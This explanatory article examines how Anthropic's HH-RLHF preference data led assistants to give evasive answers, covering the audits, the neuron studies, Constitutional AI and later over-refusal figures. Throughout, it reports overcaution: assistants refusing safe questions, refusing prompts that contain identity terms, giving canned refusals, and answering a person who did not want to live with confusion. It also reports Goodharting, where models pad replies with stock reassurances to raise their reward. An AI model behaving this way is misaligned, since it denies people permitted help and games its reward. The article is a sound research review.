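# Helpfulness, harmlessness and evasive answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data

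## How was the harmlessness data collected, and why did it reward evasive answers?

HH-RLHF is a public dataset of human judgements about the replies of AI chat assistants. The AI company Anthropic collected it to train an assistant that would be both helpful and harmless (the "HH" in the name). Bai, Jones and colleagues described the collection and the resulting models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). The dataset consists of preference pairs, each containing two replies to the same conversation, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Researchers still use it. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used it in experiments with the open model Qwen3-8B, and *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) sampled 50,000 of its 169,352 records.

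Assistants that Anthropic trained on this data often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions. An evasive answer, such as "I can't answer that", avoids harm by not engaging, without giving a reason or an alternative. A better reply to a harmful request would be an explained refusal, which gives a reason for declining and may offer safe help. Bai and colleagues attributed the evasiveness partly to how workers produced the harmlessness data.

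### From preference pairs to a trained assistant

Anthropic used the pairs in two steps. The first was to train a preference model, a language model that reads a conversation ending in a reply and outputs a single number, the reply's score. (Many papers call it a reward model.) Training pushes the scores of chosen replies above those of rejected ones. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

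P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the percentages.

The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai and colleagues took the conversations that led up to the paired replies and had the assistant write one new reply to each. The preference model scored that reply, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring replies became more likely. The researchers used 137,000 prompts from the collected data and another 369,000 written by a language model.

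The reward also included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but the researchers set it so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. RLHF therefore trained the assistant almost entirely to raise its preference model score. If the preference model gave curt and thoughtful refusals nearly the same score, RLHF could hardly teach the assistant to prefer one over the other.

### What the workers did

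The workers, mostly recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, held open-ended text conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice, information or help with writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it produce harmful output, and picked the more harmful reply.

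Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, gave two reasons for this. Two replies per turn gave the worker twice as many chances to catch the model misbehaving, and each choice also produced a labelled pair for training a preference model. Bai and colleagues added that continuing the conversation from the worse reply let workers fully trick and exploit the models, which suited other research at Anthropic on harmful behaviour. The procedure was good for finding faults, and its influence on training was a side effect.

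Anthropic largely relied on the workers' intuition about what counted as "helpful" and "harmful". Ganguli and colleagues declined to define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective. In the expanded instructions for the helpfulness task, however, Anthropic told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and that on important or sensitive questions it should be humble and encourage the person to seek expert advice.

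The labels were noisy. Anthropic chose its regular workers by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their choices. When the researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually hard, because their preference model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Noise like this matters most when two replies are close in quality. Workers who often disagree can still reliably tell instructions for a burglary from a refusal, but telling a mediocre refusal from a good one is much harder.

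The data came in three tranches, according to which models had written the replies.

| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, showing only the best-scoring of several drafts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
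| Online | RLHF-trained models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

More than three-fifths of the helpfulness pairs come from the improved models of the later tranches, compared with under 5% of the harmlessness pairs. Nearly all the harmlessness data is in the base tranche, known as harmless-base, which contains 42,000 pairs written by the weakest of the three kinds of model.

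Anthropic released the helpfulness pairs first and the harmlessness pairs later. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an outside audit, counted 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Of the training pairs, 118,263 concern helpfulness, which leaves about 42,500 for harmlessness. Each record holds two transcripts, which in the audit's example are identical up to the last reply. In the harmlessness pairs, the transcript marked "chosen" ends with the less harmful reply, and the one marked "rejected" ends with the reply the red-teamer picked.

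### Why a canned refusal scored so well

That reversal doesn't change the label on an individual pair, because a worker who judges reply B more harmful than reply A has also judged A less harmful than B. But the worker's choice also determines how the conversation continues, and this differs between the two tasks.

In an invented example, a worker asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. Reply A declines and explains that this would be a crime, while reply B suggests some likely passwords. The worker clicks B, and the dataset correctly records A as the better reply. But the conversation then continues from B. The worker asks which password to try first, and both new replies continue a conversation in which the assistant has already helped with the break-in. After A, the worker might have objected or explained that the neighbour was sending threats, and a good assistant would have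 had something useful to say in response, but no pair in the data records that exchange.

On the helpfulness task, the same rule works in the opposite direction, since the conversation always continues from the better reply. Bai and colleagues described conversations as going "up" in desirability in the helpfulness data and "down" in the harmlessness data. They concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like, because the data mostly showed what to avoid.

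Two other features of the collection probably further reduced the number of good examples, although Bai and colleagues did not connect them to evasiveness. The first is that workers indicated how strong each preference was, and Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. A red-teamer who has to pick the more harmful of two refusals has little basis for choosing, so many such comparisons would have been discarded, and the choices in the rest would have been close to random. The second is the age of the models. If the base model seldom wrote a good refusal with an explanation, workers seldom had one to compare. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues is consistent with this, since only 11.8% of the "chosen" harmless replies they sampled either refused for safety reasons or explained the problem.

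Some invented scores show what this does to training. Suppose that for a harmful request the preference model gives these scores:

- compliance: −2
- a canned refusal: 1.5
- an explained refusal: 1.6

An assistant that moves from compliance to the canned refusal gains 3.5 points. By the formula above, the preference model predicts that people will favour the refusal about 97% of the time. Adding an explanation gains only another 0.1 points, which corresponds to a preference of 52.5%, so the canned refusal alone earns about 97% of the 3.6 points available.

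The canned sentence is also much easier to learn, because it works for every harmful request and the assistant only has to recognise that a request is harmful. To explain a refusal, the assistant has to write a new answer each time and understand something of what is wrong with the request. A clumsy explanation might well score below 1.5, and training would then push the assistant back towards the canned sentence.

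The example also extends to innocent questions that merely sound sensitive. Suppose the assistant cannot tell these from harmful ones, and refusing an innocent question scores 2 points lower than answering it, while refusing a harmful one scores 3.5 points higher. If more than about 36% of the sensitive-sounding questions in training are harmful, refusing all of them scores higher on average than answering all of them. This leads to the refusal of harmless requests, known as over-refusal.

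### What Anthropic saw in training

Bai and colleagues reported that, at an earlier stage of the project, many of their RLHF models kept giving the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions. The models would tell users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues wrote that this "greatly limited these models' utility" and blamed it on over-optimising for harmlessness while under-optimising for helpfulness.

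As evidence, Bai and colleagues used a preference model with 52 billion parameters to score the replies in the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. They then trained an assistant against the same model and tracked its scores on prompts it had not seen in training. On red-teaming prompts, the assistant's scores rose to the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where there were few of the workers' comparisons. On helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed within the ordinary range of the data, with room to improve. They expected such an assistant to be very hard to red-team and not very helpful.

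The comparison fits their diagnosis well, but the scores came from the preference model that supplied the training reward. They therefore show what the training had optimised and do not directly measure how people would have rated the replies. Bai and colleagues also did not collect and train on a second harmlessness dataset in which workers picked the better reply, which would have isolated the effect of picking the worse one. The therapy advice may have come partly from the helpfulness data. The helpfulness instructions told workers to value replies that encouraged people to seek expert advice on sensitive questions, and a preference model could have learned to favour referrals from those ratings.

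More support comes from models that never went through RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues tested a rejection-sampling system, which wrote 16 replies at each turn, ranked them with a preference model and showed the worker the two least harmful. It was the hardest to red-team of the four kinds of model they tested, and in their judgement it tended to be "harmless by being evasive". This was an impression from reading transcripts, and they gave no count. If they are right, the preference model already ranked evasive replies near the top, and reinforcement learning only amplified that bias.

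Bai and colleagues used the term "hostage negotiator" for a model that could helpfully explain why a request was harmful and perhaps even persuade the person to drop it. They argued that collecting more harmlessness data of the same kind would not produce this missing behaviour. As long as refusing counts as the least harmful response, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on.

The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. In the invented example, this lowers the share of sensitive-sounding questions that are harmful, so refusing everything is no longer the best strategy. The gap between a canned and an explained refusal stays at 0.1. The fix also seems to have had a drawback. While training the final model, the researchers checked how often it assigned a higher probability to the better reply in pairs it had not seen. This did not seem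 to improve on harmlessness pairs, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason.

The final model still avoided some questions and engaged with others. Bai and colleagues printed some of its answers to an existing set of sensitive questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the model apologised and answered that it was an AI assistant with "no opinion on subjective matters like beauty", without discussing how ideas of beauty differ or whom people tend to name. When asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, it began, "No, I absolutely don't think that is accurate or appropriate", then added that mental illness has biological causes and that people who have it deserve respect.

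They picked those two examples to show the range. A longer list in their appendix is more representative, because for each question they generated 17 replies and printed the one their preference model ranked in the middle. In that list, the language model gave full and sympathetic advice to someone who feared having contracted HIV. When someone asked what to do about not wanting to live any more, it replied that it did not understand the question, which contained nothing harmful but did not help a person who may be in danger.

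Bai and colleagues recommended that later work collect harmlessness data by having workers pick the best available reply, so that conversations move in a good direction after a harmful request. In early versions of their experiment, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply. This sometimes confused them, and their mistakes got into the data, so a new round of collection would need clearer instructions.

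## How strong is the tension, and how much of it comes from the data?

Harmlessness often limits helpfulness. An assistant that won't explain how to plan a burglary is less useful to the person who asked. Bai and colleagues expected the two goals to conflict for this reason and measured the conflict by training preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

### Mixing the two kinds of data

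Anthropic's researchers varied the share of helpfulness pairs in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Every mixture contained 42,000 pairs, the number of harmlessness pairs available, so the amount of data could not explain any difference between mixtures. They trained models of several sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Then they tested each model on new pairs of both kinds, counting how often it gave the "chosen" reply the higher score.

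Models trained on only one kind of pair scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models were systematically wrong.

This is probably because the reply that engages more fully with the request is usually the better one in a helpfulness pair, but in a harmlessness pair it is often the one the red-teamer picked as more harmful. A model trained only on helpfulness pairs therefore ranks burglary instructions above a refusal, while a model trained only on harmlessness pairs may rank an evasive reply above a recipe.

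A single model may still be able to satisfy both goals. The rule "answer reasonable requests and decline harmful ones" would do well on both kinds of pair, but training on only one kind does not require a model to learn it. Models trained on a mixture did learn to handle both. Bai and colleagues suggested that these models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply accordingly.

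That would explain why larger models coped better. Their accuracy depended less on the mixture, and a second experiment gave the same result. Training a preference model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the workers' choices. The researchers gave the harmlessness pairs extra weight:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness pairs by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. A small model may only be able to learn one rough rule, which the heavier weight shifts towards refusal. A large model has more capacity to learn separate rules for different kinds of request.

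Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers tried to detect red-teaming prompts by measuring how far a model's internal activity departed from its usual pattern on helpfulness prompts. Detection improved with model size. Given one prompt of each kind, the best version identified the red-teaming prompt about 85% of the time without having seen any harmful examples. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. Larger models evidently represent the difference between the two kinds of request more clearly, although the experiment did not show that preference models use this information when they score replies.

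Bai and colleagues also added comparisons between summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, to check whether combining any two sets of preferences causes problems. Large preference models did as well on the mixture as on each set alone. The conflict therefore seems specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, or perhaps only to these two datasets. The mixing experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, because nearly all the harmlessness pairs came from conversations in which workers chose the worse reply.

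### The conflict inside small preference models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside the models. They trained 54 preference models on HH-RLHF, starting from six base models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained each base model on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both, with three random seeds for each combination.

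One of their tests used prompts from XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built to detect over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts, many with words that look dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A safe prompt might ask how Skynet wiped out humanity in the Terminator films. To test a preference model, researchers give it an answer and a refusal and check which one it scores higher.

| Training data | Correctly preferred an answer | Correctly preferred a refusal |
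|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.76% | 98.67% |
| Helpfulness only | 91.36% | 11.51% |
| Both | 63.91% | 86.08% |

Models trained only on harmlessness pairs almost always preferred refusals, whether or not the prompt was safe, and models trained only on helpfulness pairs almost always preferred answers. Both kinds had an average accuracy of just over 50% across the two prompt types. The mixed models averaged 75%, so they had learned part of the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts. Although nearly three-quarters of their training pairs concerned helpfulness, they erred more often towards caution, wrongly preferring a refusal on 36% of the safe prompts and an answer on 14% of the unsafe ones.

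Tanwar and Atanasova also measured what they called retention. They took the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks.

Those numbers overstate the loss. On safe XSTest prompts, the two single-goal models have opposite habits, so between them they get almost every prompt right. A single model could match that only by using the right habit for each prompt. The mixed models' retention on these prompts was 0.68, little more than their ordinary accuracy.

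Retention was lowest, at around 0.25, on several tests designed to catch replies that look helpful but ignore the instruction. The helpfulness-only models also did badly on those tests, and the mixed models made similar mistakes. Part of the low average therefore comes from helpfulness data that favored replies for looking helpful.

To find out how the conflict arises, the researchers examined the models' neurons, the small units whose activity feeds into the score. For each single-goal model, they listed the 10% of neurons most active on its own kind of data. Of all the neurons on either list, about 50% were on both, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random.

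They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Without the shared neurons, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons found on only one list lowered accuracy by at most a little over one point. By the researchers' measure of overlap, the shared group was about twice as large as either of the others, which may explain some of the difference.

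Shared neurons could be useful to both goals, or the goals could be competing for them. To distinguish these cases, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed model (activation patching). They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. The same neurons could therefore push a mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which model supplied the activity. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much conflict, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

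The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest. Mixing the two goals hurt larger models less in Anthropic's experiments, so competition for neurons may be mostly a problem of small models. The SmolLM2 results suggest the same. On new HH-RLHF pairs, the mixed models trailed the average of the two single-goal models by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, although the results for its largest mixed model varied widely between seeds.

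Mixing had a milder effect on Anthropic's preference models. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their scores predicted. Tanwar and Atanasova likewise found that mixed models' scores clustered closer to zero, even on items they got right. Smaller differences in score give an assistant a weaker reward for choosing the better reply.

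### What the "harmless" replies contain

These experiments took the workers' choices as given. Chehbouni and colleagues instead read about 4,200 of the "chosen" replies in harmless-base, a tenth of the total, and sorted them by what the assistant had actually done:

- **Acceptable (11.8%):** the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%):** the reply was harmless only because the model had failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or did not understand.
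- **Harmful (43.7%):** the reply answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion, and won only because the alternative was worse.

In one conversation, a user claiming to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. In the reply marked as harmless, the assistant asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

If the preferred reply in a pair is often one that failed to understand the request, a preference model can learn that not understanding a request is better than complying with it. "I don't understand the question" is also an evasive answer, so an assistant could become evasive by learning from confused replies, without learning to refuse on principle.

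The authors labelled the replies themselves, with only one person labelling each reply. When they labelled 400 replies a second time, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to giving the same label about 70% of the time. For example, one annotator judged a reply about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, while another judged it acceptable. The size of each category hardly changed between the two rounds, however, so the overall proportions are more reliable than the individual labels.

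Chehbouni and colleagues next tested what models learn from the data. They chose three older models without extensive safety training, so that any new caution would come from HH-RLHF. They trained one version of each on the helpfulness pairs and another on the whole dataset, then generated 25 replies to every XSTest prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
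|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Whole dataset | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Whole dataset | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Whole dataset | 25.95% | 62.54% |

The harmlessness pairs clearly made the models refuse, but not accurately. Each of the three still answered more than a third of unsafe prompts and refused between a sixth and a third of safe ones.

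The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that are worded differently and does not distinguish a principled refusal from a confused apology. Many replies seemed confused. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the whole dataset replied that it did not understand and asked the user to rephrase. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's replies after training on the whole dataset, but in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. The researchers did not count how many apologies were confused.

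Their training method may also have made confusion more common than it was in Anthropic's assistants. They first trained each model to imitate the "chosen" replies, including the confused ones. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. Anthropic's RLHF did not include the imitation step, so confused replies in the dataset could affect its assistants only through the preference model's scores.

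### Uneven refusals across identity groups

Refusal rates also varied widely with the group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 new prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the whole dataset refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic". The rates were 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

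In HH-RLHF, "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts. A model could therefore learn to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful request.

To test this, the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the identity terms, about 4% of the dataset, and trained the models again. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49% for GPT-2, so that model became less cautious overall. Even so, the drop in refusals of safe prompts for two of the models suggests that some of those refusals depended on which identity terms appeared in the red-teaming prompts, rather than on a conflict between the goals themselves.

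### Confused replies or principled refusals?

In a separate analysis, *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the replies in every training pair, which gives a rough estimate of how common refusals are in the data. GPT-4 Turbo tagged 4.8% of the "chosen" replies and 4.8% of the "rejected" ones as refusals.

These figures cover the whole dataset, and only about 26% of it is harmlessness pairs. Even if every refusal among the "chosen" replies came from those pairs, refusals would make up at most 18% of their "chosen" replies. This is compatible with the auditors' 11.8% and well below their 44.5% for failed replies. The tags are also uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo seems to have judged more leniently than the auditors. By its tags, at most 22% of the "chosen" replies in the harmlessness pairs were harmful, half the auditors' figure.

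Refusals could still have affected training, even though the percentages are equal. A refusal probably tends to lose in a helpfulness pair and win in a harmlessness pair, and the two effects could cancel out in the total. Revel and colleagues also compared two versions of an open preference model, one trained on HH-RLHF and one not. They estimated how much each feature of a reply changed its score when the other tagged features stayed the same. Being a refusal lowered the score by 0.12 points before training on HH-RLHF and raised it by 0.61 points afterwards.

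The same estimates can replace the invented scores used earlier to show when blanket refusal scores well. After training, being helpful added 1.08 points and being harmless added 2.09. If these effects simply add up, answering an innocent question scores about 0.5 points more than refusing it, and refusing a harmful request scores about 1.6 points more than complying. Refusing everything then becomes the better strategy once about 22% of requests are harmful, rather than 36%. The calculation leaves out tone and eloquence, which also affected the scores and might favour a full answer.

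Both routes to evasion are therefore plausible. Failed replies were much more common among the examples, but at least one preference model also learned to favour refusals in themselves. Anthropic's assistants showed signs of both. They often recommended therapy, which does not look like confusion. But the person who did not want to live was told that the question was unclear, and that answer closely resembles the failed replies in the data.

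Chehbouni and colleagues argued that other researchers had too readily accepted the trade-off as necessary for safety. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited Anthropic's work and found that about half mentioned a trade-off or a drawback of this kind. In their view, most of the apparent contradiction comes from leaving ethical considerations until late in development, and researchers use the trade-off to excuse failures such as refusing a safe question because it contains an identity term. They still accepted that the goals can conflict, for example when someone asks for instructions to kill a person.

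Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a similar view. They thought that harmlessness often constrains helpfulness, but they also attributed part of the tension to how they collected their data. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the measured tension better data would remove. That amount is unknown because none of these studies trained the same model on a cleaner set of harmlessness pairs.

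The type of request matters more than the overall size of the tension. An assistant cannot fully comply with a harmful request and remain harmless, and better data cannot change that. When a question sounds dangerous but is safe, a good answer is both helpful and harmless, so refusing serves neither goal. The goals also conflict little over how to refuse a harmful request, because an explained refusal can be as harmless as a canned one and is more useful to the person asking. The conflict can therefore explain why an assistant refuses harmful requests, but not why it refuses safe ones or gives no reason for refusing.

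## Did Constitutional AI stop the evasive answers?

Eight months after describing HH-RLHF, Anthropic published a method designed partly to eliminate evasive answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that follows a short list of written principles, the "constitution". Anthropic wanted an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but always engage with the user and explain its refusals.

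"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable query, it could also keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to workers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The red-teaming conversations may also have contributed, because one harmful message in them usually meant more would follow. An assistant that learned this pattern might keep refusing after the user had moved on to something harmless.

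Bai and colleagues described the instructions behind those choices inconsistently in their December paper. In the main text, they wrote that they had "simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response", but in a footnote they added that the evasiveness may also have come from asking workers to choose the more harmful one. In their April paper, workers chose the more harmful reply, and the opposite instruction appears only in a footnote about early trials. The December paper's main text may refer to those trials, or it may loosely describe the finished labels, since picking the more harmful reply marks the other as more harmless. The April paper describes the collection more fully and is probably the better guide.

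If new data were collected by asking workers to choose the less harmful reply, conversations would no longer continue from the more harmful one. But workers who judged only harm would still have no reason to mark down a canned refusal.

### How the method works

The first stage starts with an assistant that Anthropic trained only to be helpful, so it readily answers harmful requests. In the researchers' example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the assistant to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they instruct it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it strongly advises against the hacking for the same two reasons.

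Bai and colleagues found that the revisions were rarely evasive. The result is a refusal with an explanation. This assistant had never learned to refuse, which may be why it usually wrote another full answer when told to rewrite one. The written criticism seems to have mattered less. It was often inaccurate or overstated, and large models' revisions scored about as well for harmlessness without it.

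Each principle in this stage pairs an instruction to criticise a response with an instruction to revise it. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of four successive revisions. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones were not always better. In an example about shoplifting, the first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In the fourth round, the assistant criticised its discussion of the law as too intense for young children and removed the statement that theft is illegal. Preference models trained on human choices scored successive revisions as more harmless but less helpful, so this stage did not remove the tension between the two goals.

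The researchers next trained a plain language model to imitate the revisions. They used 182,831 red-teaming prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on ordinary answers to 135,296 helpfulness prompts.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each red-teaming prompt, and another language model compares them. The comparing model receives the conversation, both replies and one of 16 further principles. One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the pair of probabilities that the comparing model assigns to the replies, so it can record a 70% preference for one reply instead of a simple vote.

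This produced 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which people still labelled, then trained a preference model on the mixture and used reinforcement learning as before.

None of the 32 principles mentions evasiveness, so the method must have discouraged it indirectly. One likely reason is that the replies being compared were better. The alternative to a harmful reply in harmless-base was often a confused one. Both replies in the new data came from a model already trained to explain its objections, so a comparison could separate a good explanation from a poor one.

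### Were the new models less evasive?

To test the models, workers chatted with two at a time and picked the reply they preferred at each turn. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. They converted these choices into Elo scores. Only the differences between scores matter, and a lead of 100 points means that workers pick the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

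The models that went through both stages were more harmless than the "HH" model, which Anthropic had trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The first stage alone produced a model that was less helpful and more harmful than the HH model. Bai and colleagues described the final assistant as "virtually never evasive".

The harmlessness scores are weak evidence for that description because the researchers had changed the test. They now told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two similarly harmless replies. The HH model was trained on older data collected without this instruction, which put it at a disadvantage. The workers also came from Surge AI instead of Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The new standard is arguably better, but a model could now raise its "harmlessness" score by explaining its refusals,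 without becoming any safer.

The HH model's harmlessness score fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming increasingly evasive and that workers were penalising it for this. Another of their measurements supports this explanation. They trained a language model to predict how harmful a worker would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, without comparing two replies, and applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 red-teaming prompts. By this measure, the HH model kept becoming less harmful during training, although they warned that such ratings may be poorly calibrated.

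The choice of training prompts may also have made the HH model unusually evasive. To keep the comparison controlled, all the models used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, and slightly more than half were red-teaming prompts. In April, the researchers had reduced evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. An HH model trained on a mixture like that might have done better in the comparison.

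Bai and colleagues did not publish a rate of evasive answers for any model, but their appendix prints replies from the HH model and a constitutional model to 16 prompts. In eight cases, the HH model gave a canned refusal or said it did not understand, while the constitutional model never did either. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the HH model said it was unable to respond, and the constitutional model discussed interests, skills and flexibility. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the constitutional model declined, gave reasons and suggested assistance programmes.

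This is a large difference, but the researchers selected the examples, and 16 replies are too few to show that a model is "virtually never" evasive. The experiment also changed both the replies and the source of the labels. Bai and colleagues did not have people label the same pairs of replies under the new instructions, so it is unclear how much the AI labels contributed. They wrote that they had only "partially" resolved the earlier problem.

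### A different stock answer

With too much training, the constitutional models became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts or added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, explained why it was harmful, and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting, which means optimising a measure so strongly that it stops reflecting the quality it was meant to measure. The comforting phrase, like a canned refusal, fits almost any red-teaming prompt. The constitutional model also still recommended therapy sometimes. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it called the question's implied stereotypes "incredibly offensive" and suggested therapy for a user who struggled with such issues.

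To remedy this, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy, accusatory or condescending replies. They also found that using many principles made the preference model more robust. Finally, they made the labels less confident, which mattered most in a version where the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing. That model gave one option a probability close to 100%, so the researchers limited its labels to between 40% and 60%.

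The preference formula shows why this could help. If a label gives reply A a probability p, the preference model fits it exactly when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

To match a label of 99%, the preference model has to score the preferred reply about 4.6 points above the other, compared with only 0.4 points for a label of 60%. Capping labels at 60% therefore reduces the extra reward the assistant can get for making an acceptable reply more emphatic. Bai and colleagues reported that without the cap, models learned to give more extreme responses. They judged most of these remedies by reading replies and did not measure how often the stock phrases appeared.

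### Refusals in later models

Anthropic still uses a constitution, which now describes the values and judgement the company wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and says the risks of excessive caution are as real as those of harmfulness. The 2022 principles sometimes called for helpfulness but included no warning against refusing too much.

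Recent Claude models seem to refuse few harmless requests in ordinary conversation. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests. In cybersecurity tests with its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

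Even if an assistant is trained to explain its refusals, a classifier, a separate system that screens for dangerous content, can still block a request. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 would still block some benign or borderline uses in cybersecurity. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic retrained a biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

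The low over-refusal rates cannot be credited to Constitutional AI alone, because Anthropic's models, data and safety training have all changed since 2022 and these reports do not separate their effects. OpenAI has pursued the same goal with a different method, which it calls safe completions.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier ChatGPT models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent, which works badly when the intent is unclear. The new method judges the reply instead. According to OpenAI's article of the same name, training penalises replies that break its safety rules, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. An informative refusal that offers safe alternatives counts as helpful, so it earns more reward than a canned refusal even when both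 are safe. The human harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF provided little incentive of this kind.

OpenAI's example is a request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite fireworks. Its older model o3 gave these details. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld them, explained the danger and offered a checklist of questions for the manufacturer. For someone planning a legitimate display, this answer is less useful than o3's but much more useful than a bare refusal.

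OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe replies were less severe. The two models differ in many ways besides the training method, but OpenAI also found benefits in controlled experiments, which makes it more likely that the method itself helped.

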